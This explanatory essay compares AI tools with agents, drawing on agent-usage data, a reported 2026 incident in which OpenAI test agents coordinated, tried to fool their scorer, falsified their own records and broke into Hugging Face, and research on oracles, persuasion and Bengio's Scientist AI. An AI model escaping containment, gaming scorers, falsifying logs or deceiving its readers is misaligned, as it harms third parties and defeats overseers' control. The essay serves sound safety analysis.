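In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, collected 177,436 software functions that people connect to AI agents, such as one that searches a database or one that sends an email. All used the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to other software. A language model sorted them by whether they read data, reason about it, or act on something outside the agent. People who checked a sample of the labels agreed with 81 per cent of them.

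Of the functions, 51 per cent read, 13 per cent reason and 36 per cent act, but the share of downloads that went to functions that act rose from 27 per cent in November 2024 to 65 per cent in February 2026. Much of the growth came from general-purpose functions that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. Stein also found that the number of packages able to make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

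These figures measure use only roughly. Stein had download data for only 3,854 of the 19,388 packages, and counted each download as one use of every function in the package. Developers may also download a package, try it once and abandon it. About 90 per cent of the downloads were for packages used mainly in software and other computing work, so the trend may not hold for health agencies or foreign ministries.

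An agent that can act may still need a person's approval first. Stein cites a survey in which 68 per cent of organisations using agents typically allowed at most ten steps before a person intervened. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents it examined. Users could not easily intervene in five of the 30 until the agent had finished.

The length of the tasks that agents can complete has grown quickly. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures this with a "time horizon". A system with a 50 per cent horizon of one hour succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and at 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. METR later estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos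 Preview.

METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable, because it has too few tasks that long. In March 2026 it also corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Succeeding half the time is not good enough for most serious work. If an agent with a 16-hour horizon were equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, it would be 99 per cent reliable only on tasks of up to about 14 minutes. Real failures may follow another pattern, but such an agent may still need checking every quarter of an hour.

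Gwern predicted the general direction best. People have let language models act, and in software they have cut back human review when it slowed them down. This supports his first argument much more than his second, since none of these figures compares what a model learns as an agent with what it would have learned as a tool. Barak described well how early chatbots were built, but building them that way did not keep them from becoming agents. Drexler was partly right. Most organisations in the survey that Stein cites limited how many steps their agents could take alone, and developers have published thousands of specialised functions for agents to call. But a single general model usually chooses among those functions, which is closer to the general agent that he thought unnecessary.

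### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, and OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other and from the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they did between 7 and 13 July.

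Some of the test's tasks were mistakenly made impossible, and agents that received one often looked for a way to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and one agent sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks.

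The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents could already produce passing answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got them. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the records the investigators examined contained small falsifications. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, adds in a summary with the same title that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

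The investigation had limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says that any important removal is noted in the report. The investigators did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. They spent six days at the company and had 70,000 messages and files to analyse, which would take one person 29 working weeks at a minute each. They therefore relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

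The case illustrates the harm autonomy can cause. If the same model had been a tool, it might have proposed the same attack, but a person would have had to carry it out. Instead, agents given impossible test tasks attacked another company without being told to. The incident was far from an existential catastrophe, and a hacking test is an unusual setting. But according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents at four large AI companies deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

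OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* reports that the company promised tighter limits on internet access, better isolation, closer monitoring of agents' reasoning, and a faster response to alarms. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

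These measures did not solve the problem. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported on 1 September that AI companies could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments. On 20 September another OpenAI agent got around internet restrictions during training. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then stopped the affected run and said it would pause all other training, testing and operation of its most capable models with connected tools.

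### Proposals to stop at tools

The mildest proposals let a model suggest actions but require something else to approve them. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, recommend that a separate system authorise each action under fixed rules. Low-risk actions could go ahead automatically, medium-risk ones would need a person's confirmation, and high-risk ones would need independent verification. This keeps much of an agent's speed, but it works only if the agent can't get around the separate system. The agents in the Hugging Face incident got around several barriers.

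Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, goes further in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), arguing that society should not build systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent all at once. Developers could still build systems that lack at least one of these properties, such as a driverless car or a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. He thinks such tools could provide most of what people want from advanced AI. To enforce the restriction, he proposes legal limits on the computation used to train and run a system, and strict liability for systems that combine all three properties, which means developers would pay for the harm their systems cause even if they were not negligent.

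The main objection is that voluntary restraint fails under competition. Gwern calls reliance on tools an unstable equilibrium, because anyone who switches to agents gains an advantage over those who do not. He points to the US military, which had insisted it would never use fully autonomous drones. By 2019 its papers were discussing weapons whose actions people could audit only afterward.

A simple example illustrates the objection and how liability could change the outcome. Suppose two companies each earn 10 if both sell tools. If only one switches to agents, it earns 15 and the other earns 4. If both switch, each earns 8. Each company earns more by switching, whatever its rival does, but when both switch, both earn less than if they had kept selling tools. Now suppose that, under the law, a company selling agents can expect to pay L in damages. Switching then earns 15 − L instead of 10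 if the rival sells tools, and 8 − L instead of 4 if the rival sells agents. If L is greater than 5, each company earns more by selling tools, whatever its rival does.

So the objection is strong against promises and weaker against enforceable rules. Liability deters a company much less when the damages would exceed everything it owns, and an existential catastrophe might leave no court to award them. That is a reason to add limits that apply before any harm occurs, as Aguirre proposes. Rival states would have to accept similar limits, or companies would face the same temptation internationally.

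Enforcement would also be difficult because autonomy is largely a setting in the scaffold. Inspectors can look for the large data centres that train the most capable models, but they cannot easily tell whether a customer has switched off requests for approval. A rule that allowed a very capable general model to be used only as a tool would be easy to break in private, particularly if the customer had its own copy of the model. A developer that kept the model on its own computers could at least monitor how customers used it and refuse to connect it to certain functions.

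The competitive pressure to use agents also varies between protective applications. A health ministry that buys forecasts does not lose business by taking a day to consider them, and a DNA supplier gains little by letting its screening software do more than flag an order. The pressure is much stronger in cyber defence, where attackers may use agents, and in AI research, where companies are racing each other.

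## How a system that only gives answers can cause harm

A system that only answers questions can still cause harm because people act on its answers. They may follow a plan they do not understand, give the system more power on its own advice, or react to a forecast in a way that makes it come true. They may also use correct answers for harmful purposes. Some of these harms require a system that pursues a goal, while others could come from any sufficiently capable tool.

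### Plans that people cannot check

Karnofsky wanted a tool to display its plan and leave the decision to people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute Karnofsky was criticising, objected in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that people often cannot judge the plan. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and its user asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible move sequences. If a system offers a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people cannot tell by reading the sequence whether the protein will fold as the system claims. After a dozen answers like these, people would be taking the system's plans on trust.

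One remedy is to reward the system for plans that people understand. Yudkowsky argued that this creates new problems, because the system must then choose its words by predicting how people will react to them. In an example he borrowed from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system answers that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and dies by suicide, which makes the forecast correct and gets rid of the disease at no cost. A system rewarded for good outcomes instead of accuracy could also give false reasons for a plan it scores highly. Yudkowsky did not claim that any particular failure was certain. He thought that "just make suggestions" sounds simple only in English, and he expected to find a flaw in any precise version.

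The main reply is that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Yudkowsky's own example of a hard search was Rubik's cube. Researchers took about 30 years to show that 20 moves are enough from any starting position, but anyone can check a 20-move solution by turning the cube. Similarly, a programmer can reproduce a reported software flaw, and a laboratory can make the protein and test it. Such tests have limits, since a protein that kills cancer cells in a dish may harm patients years later. People also cannot try out a plan beforehand if it can be carried out only once, such as a worldwide response to a new threat.

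In September 2021, Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a long written discussion with Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI. Ngo suggested that a system trained mainly to answer questions could understand the world better than people do without learning to pursue goals over long periods. He argued that evolution rewarded people for seeking power, and that training on scientific problems would reward this much less. He described a planner that receives a hypothetical situation and a goal, and returns a plan without trying to achieve anything itself.

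Yudkowsky replied that this planner would be somewhat safer but still dangerous. If its user describes the real world as the hypothetical situation, the planner will search for actions that have powerful effects on the real world. One more line of code could then carry out the plan. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* also places the danger in the search, because it is hard to specify a search for powerful plans that excludes the lethal ones. As with the harsh quarantine in the outbreak example, a plan can score well and still damage something its goal leaves out.

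Much of the disagreement was about what the plan would have to achieve. Yudkowsky accepted that a system that only produced machine-checkable proofs would be much easier to make safe, but he knew of no proof that would stop other people from building dangerous AI. He thought stopping them would take something drastic. His deliberately impractical example was a swarm of microscopic machines that melt the processors used for AI, and few people could check a design for such machines. Ngo hoped that AI systems could make a breakthrough in safety research before they became very good at seeking power.

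Neither had strong evidence at the time. Models have since become much better at science and mathematics while still working as question-answering systems, which supports Ngo's view. But developers have also turned the same models into capable agents with little extra work, as Yudkowsky's remark about one more line of code would suggest. His objection is strongest when people ask for a single sweeping plan. It is much weaker for a program that flags DNA orders, because its answers are short and a person can investigate each one.

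### When the best plan gives the system more power

Armstrong raised a different problem in *Tools want to become agents*. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best way to reach a goal with the resources they have. The tool is one of those resources and, if it is very capable, may be the most valuable. The best plan could then be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This might not be obvious from the plan, which could involve copying the software into another system, or getting people to consult the tool so often and follow its advice so closely that it in effect acts through them.

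A tool that only gives answers can cause harm without wanting anything. In the earlier outbreak example, letting the system act alone kept infections at 100, compared with 112 if an official had to approve each action. A tool that ranked the options only by infections avoided would put letting the system act alone first, just as a map program puts the fastest route first. An official who saw both figures could decide that the small gain was not worth the loss of control.

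Deception requires a system to choose its answers by the effects they will have. Suppose a plan would save 100 lives but would also give the system new powers. Officials would accept it half the time if the report mentioned those powers and 90 per cent of the time if the report hid them. A tool that scores the plan by what it would achieve if carried out gives it 100 in both cases, so hiding the powers would not improve the score. A system that chooses its report by the report's effects would expect to save 50 lives with an honest report and 90 with a misleading one. It would therefore choose to mislead, pursuing its goal by influencing its readers even though it can only produce text.

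Readers of Armstrong's post objected that a tool is passive and that its user can tell it to do one task and stop. Armstrong answered that even if a tool stops after suggesting a plan, the plan may turn it into an agent. Another reader pointed out that Google Maps does not give a route to Timbuktu to someone who asks for the way to Tunbridge Wells. This is a good answer for narrow tools, since a map program considers only routes and so cannot recommend changes to itself. But a general planner could consider any use of its owner's computers, including new uses of itself.

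Armstrong acknowledged that his argument held in a simple imagined case and that nobody knew how far it applied to real systems. Users could guard against the obvious version by rejecting any plan that extends the system's permissions, but they might miss an indirect one, such as advice to save money by dismissing the staff who check the system's forecasts.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

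A published forecast can change the event it predicts. Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI system's estimate of the chance of a run on a bank. If the estimate is below 50 per cent, most customers leave their money where it is, and a run happens with probability 20 per cent. If the estimate is higher, customers hurry to withdraw, and the probability rises to 95 per cent. Both 20 and 95 per cent are therefore correct forecasts once the newspaper has published them. Their expected Brier scores, where lower is better, are:

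- Forecast of 20 per cent: 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16.
- Forecast of 95 per cent: 0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95² = 0.0475.

A system rewarded for accuracy does better by publishing the 95 per cent forecast, because that forecast causes the run, and a nearly certain event is easier to predict than an uncertain one. This requires no hostility towards the bank.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a forecast that remains correct after publication a fixed point. They prove that accuracy scores can reward a dishonest forecast even when there is only one fixed point. For example, suppose a published forecast p makes the chance of a bank run 0.15 + 0.25p. The only fixed point is 20 per cent, with an expected score of 0.16, where lower is better. A forecast of 5 per cent reassures customers and lowers the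 true chance to about 16 per cent. This forecast is off by 11 percentage points but gets a better score, 0.149, because the outcome has become more certain. Errors of this size were common in Oesterheld and colleagues' simulations.

Better scoring rules can help. In a model of yes-or-no questions, Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, constructs a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if forecasts have only limited influence on a yes-or-no question, a suitable rule can bring the forecast with the best expected score as close to a fixed point as the rule's designer likes. No rule can guarantee this for questions with more than two outcomes. Even an honest forecaster could give the disastrous forecast in the bank example, since both it and the harmless one are honest.

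If developers score the system on events that its published forecasts influenced, training can reinforce forecasts that steer events, whether or not the system plans to do so. Consequence-invariant training aims to remove this incentive. Even a system that has never had the incentive can start a bank run by mistake. If it wrongly estimates the chance of a run at 60 per cent and the newspaper prints that estimate, the chance becomes 95 per cent.

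### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. It works as follows:

1. Someone asks a question whose answer a program can later check.
2. In a small, random share of cases, called erasures, the answer stays hidden from everyone. The program waits for the event and scores the answer.
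3. In every other case, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.

The reward is I × S, where S is the accuracy score and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. The oracle can therefore earn reward only in a world where nobody sees its answer, so its best strategy is to predict what will happen in that world, and it would gain nothing by manipulating readers. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a diagram in which nothing in the readers' world affects the reward.

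This removes the incentive to cause a bank run, but an answer can still cause one. The oracle reports how likely a run would be without any forecast. If that chance is 20 per cent, the newspaper can safely print it. If the bank is already in trouble and the chance is 60 per cent, printing the figure raises the chance of a run to 95 per cent.

Armstrong and O'Rourke showed how reading a forecast can change the outcome by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Once people had read a company's forecast, its profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true for this company, but only because the forecast raised the profit. The network's error fell to zero for forecasts that nobody read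 but stayed high for published ones.

For warnings, a forecast of what would happen if nobody read the forecast may be exactly what people need. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that someone who asks about future risks wants predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. "A million people will die if nobody acts on this report" is such a prediction. But a health ministry would next ask whether its response will be enough, and the oracle does not predict that.

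The design also restricts what people can ask. Asking whether a treatment works is useful only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. People also must not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first would then be predicting a world in which they had read the second one's answer.

Erasures have drawbacks. If the system hides one answer in 100, it needs 100,000 questions to collect 1,000 scores, and a hidden answer could be the one that would have alerted people to a pandemic. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world that the system models while planning. People then receive every answer, but they depend on the system to model correctly a world in which nobody reads the answer.

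Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose limiting an oracle to a short list of answers that people consider safe, such as "yes" and "no". This rules out long manipulative messages and complicated plans. It does not prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, since people always read the answer. The limit can also fail when people split a question between oracles, because two oracles that can each send 32 safe messages can together send 1,024 combinations, some of which may be dangerous.

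### Misuse and persuasion

A system that only answers questions can still contribute to a catastrophe if people act on its answers. A government agency that wanted to seize power could ask a system how to break into its rivals' computers and mislead the public, while its own staff decided when to act and what to hide. The harm would be existential if the takeover became permanent. A system capable of giving this help could arrive before anyone builds a dangerous autonomous one. However, human conspirators have to communicate and buy equipment, which leaves evidence for investigators, and they can direct only a limited number of systems at once. Developers can also control who has access and use guardrails to block dangerous answers.

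Persuasion is one skill such people could use. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with an AI or a person, typically for 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was an AI or a person. The table gives the change in agreement, in percentage points, compared with people who had a neutral chat.

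| Human persuaders | Their effect | Lead of the AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

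The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the amount they write. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants mostly could not tell when their partner was giving false information.

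In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable.

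The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers with only a £1 bonus at stake, so the results may not carry over to an election or a security decision. The fading matters less for one-time decisions, because an official who approves a dangerous plan may regret it only when it is too late. The findings also support the earlier worry that a written explanation can increase trust in a wrong answer. Short answers would help, though even the restricted AI was as persuasive as a coached debater.

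In all four experiments the researchers set the AI's aim in its instructions, and anyone else who controls such a system could do the same. Hackenburg and colleagues add that companies building these systems could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

### Losing influence without a rogue agent

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if no AI system plots against it. Economies and governments serve people fairly well at present, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work. Labour receives about 60 per cent of US national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. If AI does most of the work, people lose their wages and the influence that comes with them. A government funded by taxes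 on AI profits also has less reason to care what its citizens want.

The same competition that pushes companies from tools to agents would drive the change. AI-run companies could then spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising, which would make laws against the trend harder to pass. For a long time people might not feel poorer. If output tripled while the share paid to workers fell from 60 to 20 per cent, for example, total wages would stay the same. In the extreme case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy, and people could no longer afford necessities.

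Much of this argument concerns systems that do jobs and make decisions, which are usually agents, but tools could cause a milder version of the harm. If managers who follow an AI adviser earn more than managers who question it, companies will promote the obedient ones, and eventually people will approve decisions that they no longer really make. This could happen even if every answer were honest and correct. A method that makes one system do what its user wants would not prevent it, because every user would be getting what they asked for.

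One objection is that earlier machines also replaced workers and left most people better off. Kulveit and colleagues reply that those machines took over narrow tasks, so people could move to more complex work, whereas AI may eventually do that work too. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. Progress could be interrupted if mass unemployment reduced demand for what AI companies sell, or if voters restricted AI while their votes still counted. Kulveit and colleagues give a plausible mechanism, but they do not measure how quickly people would lose influence or show that they could not recover it. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

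### Which harms require a system with goals

| Harm | From a tool without goals | What goals add |
|---|---|---|
| A plan that people cannot check | An accidental flaw | A deliberate trap |
| A plan that gives the system more power | An open recommendation | A disguised one |
| A self-fulfilling forecast | An accidental effect on events | A forecast chosen for its effect |
| Misuse and persuasion | Help with a person's harmful aim | Persuasion for the system's own aim |
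| Gradual loss of influence | Too much reliance on good advice | Deliberate efforts to increase reliance |

A tool without goals can still cause every kind of harm in the table. Removing goals would, however, eliminate the harms that are hardest to test for, because only a system that pursues a goal can deliberately behave well during a test. Misuse and the gradual loss of influence depend mainly on what people do with the answers, so both would remain even if developers could build a perfectly honest predictor.

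## Training a predictor that has no goals of its own

A system without goals would not deceive people deliberately, but developers would need a way to train a very capable system that never acquires goals. The most developed proposal is the Scientist AI, which the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues set out in 2025. Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, to build it. The system would imitate an idealised theoretical scientist who tries to understand the world but not to change it. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues compare the system to the laws of physics, which predict where an apple will fall but do not favour any outcome.

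In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues planned three uses for the system. Scientists could use it to assess hypotheses and speed up research, for instance in medicine. Companies could use it as a guardrail that checks an AI agent's proposed actions. AI researchers could use it to help build superintelligent systems, a task that Bengio and colleagues consider particularly dangerous to give to agents. In an April 2026 interview with Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio urged companies not to let untrusted AI systems design the next generation of AI.

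### How a model acquires goals that nobody chose

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the current version of the design. The paper uses "implicit agency" to mean goal-directed behaviour that a system's designers never specified and may not be able to detect in its answers.

They argue that both stages of ordinary training can produce implicit agency. In the first, a model learns to continue text that people often wrote to persuade others or protect themselves, so it may imitate those drives. The second rewards answers that people rate highly, which favours whatever wins approval, including flattery, and a more capable system might win approval by deceiving people.

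The Scientist AI changes both stages. Its training data present human writing as something to explain rather than imitate, and its training never rewards answers for their effect on anyone.

### From a company's claim to a released answer

Suppose a company announces that its new drug prevents infection with a certain virus. An ordinary language model would learn to produce similar sentences. The Scientist AI would handle the announcement in four steps:

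1. A program stores the announcement as "the company asserted, on this date, that the drug works". This step is called contextualisation. The program stores a statement as plain fact only if it is a direct measurement, the output of a computer program or a proven result.
2. A neural network called the Predictor estimates the probability that the drug works, given all the stored records.
3. A second model, the Explainer, proposes statements that could account for the evidence. It has to include "the drug works", and it might add "the company needs investors". The Predictor estimates the probability of each statement, and the system can average over several sets of explanations to improve its answer.
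4. A scaffold releases or withholds the answer. It first uses the Predictor as a guardrail, to estimate how much the answer would increase the risk of harm.

The predictor is trained to estimate the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability obtained by updating a prior estimate on all the evidence. For example, suppose one in ten candidate drugs works, and companies announce success for 90 per cent of the drugs that work and 30 per cent of those that don't. An announcement of success raises the probability that a drug works from 10 to 25 per cent, since 0.09/(0.09 + 0.27) = 0.25. If an independent laboratory then reports success, and such a report is 16 times as likely for a drug that works as for one that doesn't, the probability rises to 84 per cent.

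If a thousand websites copied the announcement, the probability would hardly change, because the company's statement already explains the copies. Fornasiere and colleagues make a similar point about an internet full of claims that the Earth is flat. A model trained on the raw text might repeat the claim, but one trained on contextualised text would learn more about the people who make it.

Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest if its answers depend only on the prior, the data and the class of models it uses, and not on the effects those answers would have. An honest Predictor can still be wrong if the data are poor.

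LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example of a withheld answer. A user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that they would, and a 30 per cent chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the scaffold returns only "noprediction".

The 2026 paper measures the added risk as a change in the logarithm of the odds. If the risk without an answer were 1 per cent, releasing the toxin answer would multiply the odds of harm by about 42, from 1:99 to 3:7. Under this rule, a rise from one in a million to two in a million counts about as much as a rise from 10 to 18 per cent, because both roughly double the odds. That suits existential risks, where even a small probability matters. But the rule also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice. During an outbreak, a health agency might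 suffer more from having no forecast than from an imperfect one, and Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis.

### Training without feedback from consequences

In consequence-invariant training, developers never reward, penalise or select a Predictor based on the actual or expected effects of its deployed answers. They train it only to match the posterior for a fixed set of records. They may add later events to a new dataset and train another Predictor on it, but may not use those events to adjust the current one.

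This excludes reinforcement learning that rewards a model for users' approval or for any other effect of its answers. Less obviously, it also excludes keeping several versions of a model and picking the one whose published forecasts proved most accurate. In the earlier example of a forecast that starts a bank run, the version that caused the run would appear most accurate. Developers could still use some rewards. For instance, they could reward a component that chooses database searches if success means a more accurate answer to the current question.

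A Predictor trained this way can still forecast the effects of its own answers. The scaffold can query it for the probability of a bank run if the published forecast were 20 per cent, and then if it were 95 per cent. If each forecast would come true if published, the scaffold's code selects one by a rule that people have written and can inspect, such as preferring the less harmful one, so the preference isn't hidden in the Predictor.

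Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically, as a symmetry. If two future outcomes are interchangeable given the past and the prior, swapping them should not change how training proceeds. In one of their examples, a marker moves left or right one step at a time, and published forecasts influence its direction. A Predictor with this symmetry can pull the marker towards a point on the right only if it pulls equally towards the matching point on the left, so it cannot steer the marker to a chosen side. It could still steer the marker to the centre, because swapping left and right leaves the centre unchanged.

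The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the real world has and whether the system's language can express them. The paper does not analyse either question. An outsider also cannot easily test for the property by asking the Predictor questions, so developers would have to build it into the training procedure and show that they had done so.

### The bound on dangerous Predictors

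The paper's main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. The designers first specify a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. A Predictor is dangerous if using it, even behind its guardrail, would raise the odds of that event by more than a limit the designers have chosen. The theorem states:

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Bengio and colleagues define R_shell and C_bad by grouping all possible Predictors into bands of similar training error. Before training, when the network's settings are random, some fraction of each band is dangerous. R_shell is the largest of these fractions. C_bad is the largest factor by which training could increase the dangerous fraction of any band.

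The proof relies on the Predictor being in one of the bands at any point in training. Within each band, the chance that the Predictor is dangerous is at most C_bad times the band's original dangerous fraction, and so at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall chance is an average over the bands, so it is also at most C_bad × R_shell.

How useful the bound is depends on the values of R_shell and C_bad. If R_shell is 10⁻¹² and C_bad is 10⁴, the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most 10⁻⁸, or one in 100 million. With the same R_shell, a C_bad of 10¹¹ gives a bound of 0.1, which would be far too high for a powerful system. If C_bad is 10¹² or more, the bound is at least 1, so it doesn't limit the probability at all.

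The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm would require many errors that fit together. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, illustrates this with the board game Go. If only one move in 100 is good enough, a player who moves at random has a chance of 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰, of making 100 good moves in a row.

Go also shows why C_bad matters. The program AlphaGo learned to win despite those odds because its training rewarded winning. Rewarding a behaviour can make it common, however rare it was before training. Bengio and colleagues expect C_bad to be small because consequence-invariant training does not reward harm or any other effect of the answers. Training could then favour dangerous Predictors only if they happened to share some feature that it does reward.

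### What the mathematics establishes

Only part of the safety case is proved. The rest consists of assumptions and informal arguments.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The bound follows from the definitions of C_bad and R_shell | Proved |
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| Training brings the Predictor close to the posterior on the questions people ask | Assumed |
| A guardrail using the exact posterior would keep the total risk within the limit | Assumed |
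| Nobody has rigged the prior or the data to steer the answers | Assumed |
| Dangerous Predictors are very rare among equally accurate ones | Argued to be plausible |
| Training does not greatly increase their share | Argued to be plausible |
| The Predictor understands statements as people intend them | Argued to be plausible |

The theorem requires only that C_bad be finite, which is not enough to make the bound useful. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute C_bad or R_shell in practice. They suggest searching for dangerous Predictors among those with similar training error. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but a search that found none would not confirm it. The accurate Predictors that people would want to use are also hard to sample, because a network with random settings will almost never forecast well.

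The assumption about total risk is also hard to satisfy. A guardrail that checks one answer at a time may let through many answers that are harmful together. If each of 100 answers raised the odds of a catastrophe by 5 per cent, and the effects multiplied, the odds would rise about 130-fold. The paper suggests giving the system an overall risk budget to divide among its answers, but leaves the details to future work.

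Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler result that does not need C_bad. If the Predictor gets arbitrarily close to the posterior with enough computation, and a guardrail using the exact posterior would be good enough, then the whole system eventually becomes safe. But real training stops at some point, and this result does not rule out that the Predictor is dangerous when it does.

Both results measure risk by the posterior rather than by what is true, so even a perfectly trained Predictor could miss a new hazard if the data contain no sign of it. The rarity argument also covers only harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones. A single mistaken answer that helped someone make a pathogen could be catastrophic without any hidden goal, and the guarantee does not cover such mistakes.

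### Hidden goals and shared errors

A goal-seeking process might arise inside the Predictor even if training doesn't reward it. To forecast what a fraudster will do, the Predictor has to represent how fraudsters plan, and a similar planning process might come to influence its own answers. Training would do little to remove that process if it produced accurate answers during training and misleading ones only rarely afterwards.

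Bengio and colleagues reply that a dangerous process of this kind would have to either show up in the Explainer's written reasons, where people could find it, or cause a coordinated pattern of errors, which the theorem already counts as dangerous. Training must also include many questions about harm, so that errors on them are penalised. The argument about errors again depends on C_bad and R_shell being small. The argument about written reasons has a gap, which the paper acknowledges, because the network may contain information that never appears in words.

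One LawZero experiment gives some reason to take this worry seriously. Researchers disturbed the internal calculations of ordinary language models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, while the models read one sentence in a text, then asked them which sentence it was. According to LawZero's *Research* page, all the models could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. One of the disturbances, switching off part of the network at random, is also a common training technique, so a model that detects it might be able to distinguish training from real use and behave differently in each. The experiment does not show that any model does this, and it did not test a Scientist AI.

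Another weakness of the rarity argument is that a single feature could cause many errors at once. Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor serving as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might require the guardrail to pass 100 harmful messages to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If one Predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, only a fraction 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ of Predictors would make them all.

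This figure is meant only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume independence. Without independence, the fraction could be vastly larger. Suppose one Predictor in 1,000 treats every message in a warm tone as harmless, and all the chatbot's harmful messages have a warm tone. Then at least one Predictor in 1,000 makes all 10,000 errors. With R_shell at 10⁻³, even a C_bad of 10 gives a bound of 1 per cent.

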